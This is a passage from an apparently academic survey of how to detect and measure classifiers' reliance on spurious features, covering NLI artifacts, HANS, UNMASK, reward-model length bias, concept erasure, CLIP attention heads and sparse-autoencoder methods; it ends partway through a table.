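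Poliak and colleagues tested a classifier that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common label, but for different reasons. In one dataset, whose creators had swapped words automatically, the false hypotheses were often ungrammatical. In another, the classifier reached 86.6%, above the best published result for models that also saw the premise (80.6%). Many hypotheses in that dataset are claims that something was sentient or aware, and one can often guess the label without the premise because experts are sentient and a campaign is not. Such guesses rely on knowledge about the world, so calling this an artifact would be misleading.

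A *partial-input classifier* of this kind shows that a cue is available in the data, but not that a classifier trained on the whole input uses it. Without the premise, the partial-input classifier has nothing else to learn from.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three full NLI models. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues took the drop as evidence that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But a model that used only the hypothesis, in the same way as their classifier, would have scored 0% on the hard pairs, so DIIN's 72.7% suggests that it used a mixture of artifacts and other features. Some of the hard pairs may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

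A better test is to change the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a partial-input classifier had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer. Models given both premise and hypothesis often changed their answer to match the new premise, even when the hypothesis contained a strong cue for the old label.

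That study used one network, RoBERTa, and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and includes language models that learn from a few examples in the prompt. It reports that some models trained on full inputs do rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

Researchers still train hypothesis-only classifiers, partly to remove artifacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a pretrained transformer as the classifier. Product-of-experts training gives less weight to examples that such a biased classifier already classifies confidently, so the main model is less likely to learn the same cues.

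### Word overlap and the HANS test

Some cues involve both the premise and the hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot find them. Workers often wrote an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A classifier could therefore learn to label any hypothesis made up of the premise's words as entailed, regardless of word order.

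*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test for three versions of this rule. The *lexical overlap* rule accepts any hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise. The *subsequence* rule also requires those words to be consecutive in the premise, and the *constituent* rule requires them to form a complete grammatical unit there. For each rule, HANS has 5,000 pairs in which the rule gives the right answer and 5,000 in which it gives the wrong one. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of BERT, a leading language network at the time, after training on MultiNLI. Guessing would give 50%, because HANS combines "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label.

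| Rule | Example | Is the rule right? | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | Yes | 95% |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors | No | 16% |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge → The student called the judge | Yes | 99% |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | No | 4% |
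| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | Yes | 98% |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept | No | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set, but it usually predicted entailment on the HANS pairs where word overlap wrongly suggests it. Its predictions did not depend on overlap alone, though, since it rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from an "if" clause or similar in the premise. It rejected none that only swapped the premise's subject and object.

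Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76% accuracy, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so their errors probably did not come from the rules HANS was designed to test.

The training data explains much of BERT's behaviour. MultiNLI contains 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time. The other two rules are right about 95% of the time, which is also how often the background matches the bird in Waterbirds. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could label those pairs correctly with a second shortcut while still using the first.

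Other work had shown that BERT encodes grammatical information, such as which noun is the subject of a verb, so McCoy and colleagues suspected that training on MultiNLI had not taught BERT to use that information for inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, increasing its size by about 8%, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to essentially 100%.

BERT may partly have learned the templates that generated the added training pairs. When McCoy and colleagues withheld some templates from training, BERT misclassified every entailed pair with a passive premise, presumably because the passive premises it had seen never entailed their hypotheses. On another group's overlap test, where the correct answer was non-entailment, the added pairs raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

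Better pretraining helps classifiers avoid relying on some of the rules. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI. RoBERTa is similar to BERT but has more pretraining. On examples where the rule gave the wrong answer, RoBERTa's average accuracy was 81% for lexical overlap, 30% for subsequences and 41% for constituents, while BERT averaged less than 10% on all three. BERT's scores varied widely between training runs.

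HANS, like the conflict share, measures only which feature had the stronger effect on a prediction. Grammar may therefore have contributed to every one of BERT's predictions, even in the cases where it scored 4%.

### When does a word count as an artifact?

Choosing which cues to test requires some idea of which ones are spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a very broad answer. In any task that requires understanding language, they argue, no single word should predict the label, so every correlation between a word and a label is an artifact. They call such tasks *competency problems*. With two labels, the condition for each word $x_i$ is

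$$P(y = 1 \mid x_i \text{ is present}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Even the word "amazing" should not predict a positive film review, because a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to a system that only has to classify reviews, but they argue that high accuracy from such words does not show that the system understands how reviews express an opinion.

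They also describe how human bias creates these correlations. Imagine that a writer samples examples from a perfectly balanced source, but discards a negative example containing "amazing" with probability $r$. Among the examples with "amazing" that remain, the fraction that are positive is

$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.1$ this is 52.6%, and with $r = 0.5$ it is 66.7%. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't bring it back to 50%. To detect the bias, Gardner and colleagues use

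$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed fraction, $p_0$ the fraction expected without bias, and $n$ the number of times the word occurs. For SNLI they tested 28,000 words and set a strict threshold to allow for so many tests. A threshold that strict, about $z = 5$, would take roughly 9,000 occurrences to reveal the weaker of these two biases but only about 220 to reveal the stronger. A larger dataset therefore contains more *detectable* artifacts, although each correlation is no stronger than before.

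The test flagged many common words that are only slightly biased toward a label, such as "for" and "to" for neutral. To check whether a network had learned these biases, Gardner and colleagues gave it single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 most associated words with the 50 least associated. On SNLI, the label's predicted probability was higher for the first set by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. However, single-word inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the network may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

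Eisenstein objects that this definition treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike when both predict praise, although only "amazing" affects the opinion. He also shows that datasets could rarely meet the condition. Suppose that praise and complaints are equally common and that a tenth of each uses negation, as in "isn't disappointing" or "isn't delicious". "Delicious" then appears with praise 90% of the time, even though nobody introduced a bias. The adjectives and the negations would both be uninformative only if half of all praise and half of all complaints used negation.

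For Eisenstein, then, a correlation is only a reason for suspicion, and someone who knows the task must decide whether it is spurious.

These objections are convincing if the goal is to find cues that will cause errors. Gardner and colleagues' test is still useful for listing candidates, and data from other sources can help sort them. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation is correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced NLI data but not in text written under more natural conditions. Negation is therefore an unreliable cue, whatever its role in the meaning of a sentence.

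Removing all of these correlations is harder than listing them. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a cue for the other two labels. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) questions balancing datasets at all and suggests that researchers reconsider building large training sets.

Editing examples by hand can also fail to remove correlations between single words and labels. Gardner and colleagues calculate that, under strong assumptions, edits remove these correlations if they change the label about half the time. In one set of edited yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label at close to that rate, and nearly all the correlations disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the correlations were about as strong as before.

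### UNMASK: from candidate cues to counterfactual texts

Ravuru and Srivastava try to automate the whole process, from finding cues to checking whether a network uses them. On MultiNLI, their system, UNMASK, works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair.
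2. The system repairs faulty code and removes duplicates, which reduced 625 candidates to 172. It keeps patterns that predict a label both in one part of the sample and in a separate part, and selects the ten with the best scores.
3. It takes pairs where the pattern is present but its associated label is wrong, and counts how often the network predicts that label anyway. It compares this rate with the rate for pairs without the pattern.
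4. For patterns that pass, GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label without being told what it should be.
5. The system measures how much the network's probability for the associated label changes between the original and the counterfactual pair. A pattern counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

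Step 3 alone could be misleading because pairs with many shared words but no entailment may be harder, so a network could make more errors on them without using the overlap. All ten patterns passed this step on BERT and RoBERTa, but the counterfactual texts confirmed only nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa.

In the table, the odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The changes in probability are for BERT.

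| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words make up over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
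| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
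| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava treat the cue in the last row as strong in the data but unused by the networks, though the evidence that the networks don't use it is inconclusive. BERT's probability fell more for this cue than for two of the confirmed patterns, but only 27 rewritten pairs were available, too few for a reliable test.

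The sizes of the other effects are also uncertain, because one rewrite often removes several patterns at once. In one pair, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis negates this with "neither" and "no one". The rewrite replaces these words with "cannot" and "unknown", and deletes "all" twice from the premise. These changes remove four of the ten patterns, so a fall in probability after such a rewrite is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern removed.

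Some rewrites may also have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 NLI rewrites and found that 45 clearly kept it. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the rewrites did change the label, even a perfect classifier's probability for the old label would fall by about 10 points, as much as many of the effects in the table. The comparison between networks is more reliable because both received the same rewrites. RoBERTa's probability barely moved for three of the contradiction patterns, so changed labels are unlikely to explain BERT's larger falls on those patterns.

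As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to film reviews, where the patterns were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". The counterfactual texts confirmed none of the 13 patterns they could test. They expected this, since such words express the opinion that the classifier should detect. The network may still use these words, though. Because the rewritten reviews had to stay equally positive or negative, other words could supply the same evidence and hide the network's reliance on the original ones, as happens in removal experiments.

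On comments labelled for toxicity, by contrast, all ten patterns had large effects. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. Most people would consider an insult legitimate evidence of toxicity and a mention of Islam spurious evidence. UNMASK can measure how strongly a network responds to each, but not whether the evidence is legitimate.

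Ravuru and Srivastava also tested last-layer retraining, using the confirmed patterns to form balanced groups. On BERT, it reduced the average effect of removing the patterns by 62%, but it also lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 3.4 points and did not make BERT more robust on HANS. A new last layer can evidently give less weight to word overlap without making better use of grammar. On Waterbirds, by contrast, retraining recovered information about the bird that the extractor already encoded well.

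### Length as a cue in reward models

A *reward model* gives an answer a score meant to reflect how much people would like it, and developers use these scores to train language models. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, so it is in effect a binary classifier, and its logit is usually the difference between the two answers' scores. People often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, so length can raise the score even when the extra words add nothing.

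Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained language models to maximise scores from reward models and found that the gains in reward came largely from longer answers. In their experiments, a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that this training normally brings. Reward models also respond to other features.

Ravuru and Srivastava looked for surface cues in RewardBench2, a collection of answers used to test reward models. In the part that tests whether an answer keeps to the question, answers of more than 300 words were mostly rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.4. In the safety part, apologetic words predicted the preferred answer with an odds ratio of 25.5, so a reward model that favoured apologies would gain points there. They present these findings as a rediscovery of known biases in reward models, but they did not test any reward model. The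 length cue is also the opposite of the bias towards long answers that Singhal and colleagues found, and a reward model with that bias would lose points on the part about keeping to the question.

To measure how much a reward model relies on length, one can have a language model shorten a long answer and compare the scores of the two versions. But the rewrite may also correct spelling or change the tone. *RATE* (Reber et al., 2024) addresses this by having the short version rewritten as a long one, then comparing the scores of the two rewrites instead of using the original.

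Suppose a long answer scores 3, its extra length adds 1 point, and a language model's more polished style adds 0.6. If the model rewrites the answer to be short, the rewrite scores 3 − 1 + 0.6 = 2.6, so comparing it with the original suggests that length adds only 0.4. If the model then rewrites the short version to be long again, it regains the point for length and keeps the polish, so it scores 3.6. The difference between the two rewrites is 1, the correct value for length. If the original had been the short answer, comparing it with a single long rewrite would have given an estimate of 1.6.

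The polish cancels out only if it has the same effect in both rewrites. If a language model writes better long answers than short ones, some of that difference will still look like an effect of length. UNMASK's GPT-4o rewrites differ from the originals in more than the removed pattern, so a second rewrite that restored the pattern could provide a similar check on its estimates.

### Language models as judges

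Methods like UNMASK also depend on the language model that judges the rewritten texts. To choose one, Ravuru and Srivastava tested six models on 1,350 NLI pairs from a dataset of pairs selected because people disagree about them. For each pair, they checked whether the model accepted or rejected each of the three possible labels. Five models scored between 79.5% and 81.6%, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 66.7%.

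These scores are less impressive than they look because two of the three labels are always wrong, so a model that rejected every label would score 66.7%. Qwen3-32B, the model they chose, scored 80.3% overall but accepted the correct label only 72.7% of the time. It probably does better on ordinary pairs, judging by the human check of its accepted rewrites.

Agreement with people does not show which cues a judge uses. If Qwen3-32B itself treated negation as a sign of contradiction, it would tend to reject valid rewrites in which GPT-4o had removed the negation. The human check would miss these rejections because it covered only the rewrites that Qwen3-32B had accepted.

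## Estimating shares from the network's internals

Researchers cannot always change one feature of an input without changing others. Gender and hair colour appear in the same pixels of a portrait, and GPT-4o's rewrites of sentence pairs often removed several surface patterns at once. Researchers can instead leave the input as it is and either change the network's activations or calculate how much each part of the network added to the logit.

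### Probes and amnesic probing

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a feature from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the network encodes the feature, but the network may not use it. For example, the Dominoes networks encoded the lower picture but relied on the digit above it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a feature by removing it. They studied whether BERT, which predicts words in a sentence, needs grammatical properties such as a word's part of speech. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe used from BERT's last layer of activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common value. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right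 word. Before any deletion, it did so 94% of the time. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Always guessing the commonest value | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
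| Part of speech, coarse categories | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Kind of name (person, place and so on) | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries fairly well, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's predictions at all when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. When that word was hidden, deleting the boundary information lowered BERT's score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for deleting random directions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one.

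The first row is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so deleting any 738 of them destroys most of the information, and random deletions did almost as much damage as targeted ones. The evidence for part of speech is much stronger.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy is unrelated to a property's importance, with a rank correlation close to 0. But the rank correlation in the same table is 0.77 if one first subtracts the accuracy of always guessing the most common value from the probe's accuracy. With only six properties, neither figure means much. The phrase boundaries are a better argument against inferring from a probe that a model uses a property.

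### Erasing a direction

If a feature lies along a single direction, given by a vector $u$ of length 1, one can remove it from an activation vector $h$ by subtracting the part of $h$ that points that way:

$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u$$

This removes more than intended if the core feature's direction overlaps with $u$. Suppose that $h = c\,b + s\,g$, where $b$ and $g$ are the directions for bird and background, both of length 1, and that the last layer turns $h$ into the familiar score $2c + 3s$. Let $\kappa = b\cdot g$ measure the overlap. Erasing $g$ then leaves the score

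$$(2 - 3\kappa)\,c$$

Without overlap this is $2c$, the correct value. With an overlap of 0.5 it is $0.5c$, so the score for a mallard on a lake falls from 5 to 0.5, and the background's estimated share of the logit would be 90% when its true share is 60%. With an overlap above 2/3, the sign changes and the network misclassifies every bird.

The direction also has to be estimated from data, usually as the difference $d$ between the average activations for the two values of the feature, here water and land. Most water backgrounds in the training photographs appear with waterbirds, so $d$ points partly towards the bird even when $b$ and $g$ are at right angles.

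Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at a feature exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every value of that feature. Many projections achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. For a feature with two values, it is

$$h' = h - \frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\; d$$

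where $\mu$ is the mean of the activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, assumed invertible. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this reduces to the simpler projection when the activations have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with each other. In the bird example, with $b$ and $g$ at right angles, that is true of balanced data but not of the training data:

| Data used to find the direction | Method | Score after erasure | Mallard on a lake |
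|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Either | $2c$ | 2 |
| 95% agreement | LEACE | $2c - 1.8s$ | 0.2 |
| 95% agreement | Simple projection | $-0.39c + 0.35s$ | −0.04 |

On the training data, the simple projection makes the network misclassify every bird. LEACE keeps every prediction correct, but the mallard's score falls by 4.8 out of 5, which would attribute 96% of the logit to the background. Conditional Shapley values have the same problem, since correlated features share credit.

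The LEACE score also still depends on the background. Over the whole training set, the average of $c - 0.9s$ is 0 for both backgrounds, so a linear classifier cannot use the score to predict the background. Among waterbirds alone, however, the score determines the background. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each class of the task. It also describes SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. In the bird example, SPLINCE would produce the score $24.7c - 22.3s$, which remains useful for identifying the bird but has a large negative weight on the background. When balanced data is available, using it is a simpler solution.

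Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labelled with a profession and a gender. They trained a linear classifier to predict the profession from BERT's activations. The rate at which it correctly recognised each profession differed between men and women by 19.8 points (root mean square across professions). Erasing gender from the activations reduced this gap to 8.4 points and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% but the gap grew to 15.8 points, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. This is probably because LEACE equalises the average activations for men and women over the whole dataset, while the gap compares men and women within each profession.

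The choice of eraser can greatly change the estimate. In a repeat of the part-of-speech experiment, the method of Elazar and colleagues deleted 360 dimensions without fully removing the property, while LEACE deleted 17. The older method had its largest effect at layer 6 of BERT and LEACE at layer 11, so the two would lead to different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech.

Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an earlier method called SAL, while erasing random directions had no effect. Judged by the rise in loss, the model's reliance on part of speech would look about two and a half times as large with SAL as with LEACE. They attribute the excess to damage SAL does to other features.

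### Reading off the contributions of attention heads

Erasure requires a direction that someone has already found, but in a transformer one can also start from the network's own parts. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which collect information from the image patches and add a vector to a running total. The final image vector is the sum of everything the layers have added, so each head's contribution to a class score can be calculated without the kind of approximation that logit additivity requires in a ResNet.

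Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this on CLIP. Let $t$ be the vector for the text of a class. If head $i$ adds $a_i$ to the image vector and $r$ stands for all the other terms, the score for that class is

$$t\cdot\Big(\sum_i a_i + r\Big) = \sum_i t\cdot a_i + t\cdot r$$

CLIP also rescales the image vector, but by the same factor for every class, so the heads' shares don't change. The heads in the last four layers accounted for nearly all of the direct contribution. In one model, replacing the direct contributions of all the non-attention layers with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%.

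To find out what each head contributes, Gandelsman and colleagues collected 3,498 short image descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT. For each head, an algorithm picks the description whose direction explains the most variation in the head's output, removes that direction, and repeats. One head's list begins with "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", which suggests that the head responds to places. Other heads had lists about colours, textures, shapes or the number of objects, and many had no clear theme.

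They then identified the location heads by hand and replaced the output of each with its average. The next table shows the results for three CLIP models on Waterbirds. The "background effect" is the accuracy on matching backgrounds minus the accuracy on conflicting ones, averaged over the two classes. It is calculated here from their results for each group.

| CLIP model | Background effect before | Background effect after | Worst group before | Worst group after | Worst group, random heads removed |
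|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 37 points | 18 points | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 37 points | 18 points | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 29 points | 15 points | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

The heads seem to matter four times as much in ViT-L as in ViT-H when measured by worst-group accuracy, but removing them cut the background effect by about half in all three models. After the removal, ViT-H recognised only 62% of waterbirds even on water. This difficulty with the category itself limits how much removing the background can improve its worst-group accuracy.

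The last column gives the best result from five attempts at removing ten random heads. For ViT-L, this raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points, so some of the 25-point gain may depend little on which heads are removed.

The half that remains has several possible sources. Gandelsman and colleagues measured only *direct* contributions. If an earlier layer has already mixed information about the lake into the patches showing the bird, a head that responds to animals will pass some of it on even after the location heads are removed. They may also have missed heads that respond to location among other things. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) sorts CLIP's heads into those that represent the class, the spurious feature, or both. Removing a head that represents both also removes information about the bird.

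### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

A single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate them by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \beta + \varepsilon$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the dictionary and $\beta$ is a constant vector. The numbers $f_i$, called *latents*, are mostly 0 for any one input, and $\varepsilon$ is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. In the best case, each latent stands for one thing a person can recognise, so setting a latent to 0 removes only that thing.

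Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this to remove gender from a profession classifier. Their procedure is called SHIFT:

1. Train a linear classifier on a language model's activations, using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women.
2. Find the latents that have the most effect on the classifier's output.
3. Have a person look at the words that activate each of these latents and decide whether it concerns the profession or gender.
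4. Set the gender latents to 0 and, if desired, refit the classifier.
5. Test it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

One latent in the third layer responded to female-related words in biographies of women, and Marks and colleagues removed it. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), and they kept it. Gender and profession agree perfectly in the first step, so the data give no reason to prefer either. The person's judgement in the third step replaces the conflict examples that last-layer retraining needs.

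The person can remove only the features that the autoencoder captures. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the analysis on a small language model, Pythia-70M, with a general-purpose autoencoder and with one fine-tuned for the task. The fine-tuned one exposed many more latents that affected the classifier, including detectors of gendered pronouns and names that the general one lacked. Some of the effect on the output still came from the error term $\varepsilon$, which nobody can inspect in this way.

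*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the computation needed for the second step by replacing the search for important latents with a sparse linear regression, called CircuitLasso. On three language models, CircuitLasso roughly matched SHIFT's accuracy on professions, and the classifier's outputs were nearly unrelated to gender. A person still has to identify the gender latents.

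*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automatic version of SHIFT called spurious correlation removal. In place of human judgement, it trains a second probe to predict the spurious feature and removes the latents that contribute most to it, ten in the standard setting according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

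where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{removed}}$ its accuracy after the removal, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ the accuracy of a probe trained without the spurious correlation. If these are 60%, 81% and 95%, the score is 0.6. The biased probe keeps its old weights throughout, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, and the autoencoder's error $\varepsilon$ goes back into the activations unchanged, so any trace of gender in it survives.

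The score measures the autoencoder's quality. A low score could mean that gender is spread over hundreds of latents, or that the ten removed latents also carried information about the profession. The score does not measure how much a language model relies on gender in ordinary use, because the experimenters trained the biased probe themselves.

Differences between scores are also hard to interpret. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that tests on real language models are too noisy to tell better autoencoder designs from worse ones. They propose synthetic data in which the true features are known, and find that autoencoders show some of the same faults on it as on real models. Spurious and core features are correlated by definition, and *Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that correlated features break autoencoders with few latents.

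### Heatmaps and unknown spurious features

SHIFT relies on a person to recognise a spurious latent, and heatmaps depend on the viewer in the same way. Heatmaps also show only *where* the evidence is, so Singla and Feizi could not use them to find cues that have no location. A heatmap centred on a bird is equally consistent with a network that uses the bird's beak and one that uses the sharpness of the photograph.

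In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation would reveal an artifact to someone who did not know what it was. They planted artifacts in training images so that the networks verifiably relied on them. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artifacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some heatmaps also indicated reliance on an artifact in networks that did not use it. A heatmap can therefore support an existing suspicion, but one that shows no artifact is poor evidence that a network has no shortcut.

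### Features that return after removal

A feature can also come back after removal. Another part of the network may carry it redundantly, as with the OR gate in the section on shares, or later layers may rebuild it. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit their erasers in order from the first layer to the last, each to activations that the previous erasers have changed. Erasers fitted separately to the original network may fail to remove the feature completely.

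Retraining brings features back more visibly. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) studied networks that first score an image for concepts such as "hooked seabird beak" or "lake", then classify it by a weighted sum of those scores. Six people marked the concepts that seemed spurious, which Enouen and Galhotra then deleted. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for two such networks. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts from image patches, while the Post-hoc CBM uses 10 to 30 concepts described in words.

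| Treatment | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Marked concepts deleted | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Retraining on reweighted and altered images | 79.4% | 51.9% |

The Post-hoc CBM did worse on its worst group even though the deletion removed the spurious evidence, because it had few other concepts to use. Those concepts had small weights because the background had made them unnecessary, as would happen under gradient starvation.

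After ordinary retraining, the network relied on substitutes for the deleted concepts. In one example, "water" replaced "beach", "harbor" and "lake" among the leading concepts for waterbirds, and "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. The last row uses CBDebug, a method that gives more weight to images in which the marked concepts conflict with the label and pastes or blends spurious concepts into the others. The network retrained this way relied mostly on concepts such as "duck-like body". The results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for the Post-hoc CBM in both the second and the last rows, so the substitutions are stronger evidence than the exact accuracies.

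### Competing features in vision-language models

A network can also encode a feature that fully determines the right answer and still give it little weight. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* using the Stroop task from psychology, in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour, such as "RED" in blue. When the task is to name the ink colour, the word is the spurious feature.

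CLIP chose the right description of the word for 97.8% of the conflicting images, but the right description of the ink for only 20%. With scrambled words such as "GRIV", which name no colour, it chose the description matching the ink about 78% of the time. CLIP can therefore recognise the ink colours, and its low ink score on the conflicting images is due to the competing colour word.

To find the cause, Teker and colleagues extracted a direction vector for each word and ink colour by averaging CLIP's image vectors over all images with that word or colour. The word vectors were longer than the ink vectors, averaging 6.36 against 2.99. They were also fairly distinct, while the ink vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.79. Subtracting one word's vector and adding another's always made the image match the new word better than the old one, but the same operation on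 ink colours worked for only 37% of pairs.

This is partly because the intervention is small. Going from one ink vector of length 2.99 to another at a cosine of 0.79 moves the image by only about 1.9, less than a third of the length of a single word vector. The failure of such a small intervention is weak evidence that CLIP does not use ink. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that their averages may miss part of the colour information if it is spread more widely.

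Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, try to control the mixture and measure it at the same time. They keep a multimodal model's weights $W$ fixed and add several small trainable updates $\Delta W_g$, one for each kind of evidence, such as the plot of a film or the look of its poster. An instruction such as "focus on semantic content" sets a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 for each update:

$$W' = W + \sum_g g\,\Delta W_g$$

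Their measure, *reliance sensitivity*, is the average size of $\partial \log p/\partial g$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. In the bird example, with a gate $g$ on each term of the score, both sensitivities shrink by the same factor as confidence grows. Their ratio stays at 2 to 3, as in the logit, even where redundancy keeps a removal test from detecting either feature. The last column of the next table gives Chung and colleagues' sensitivities as shares.

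| Instruction | Core sensitivity | Spurious sensitivity | Core share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on core features | 0.184 | 0.071 | 72% |
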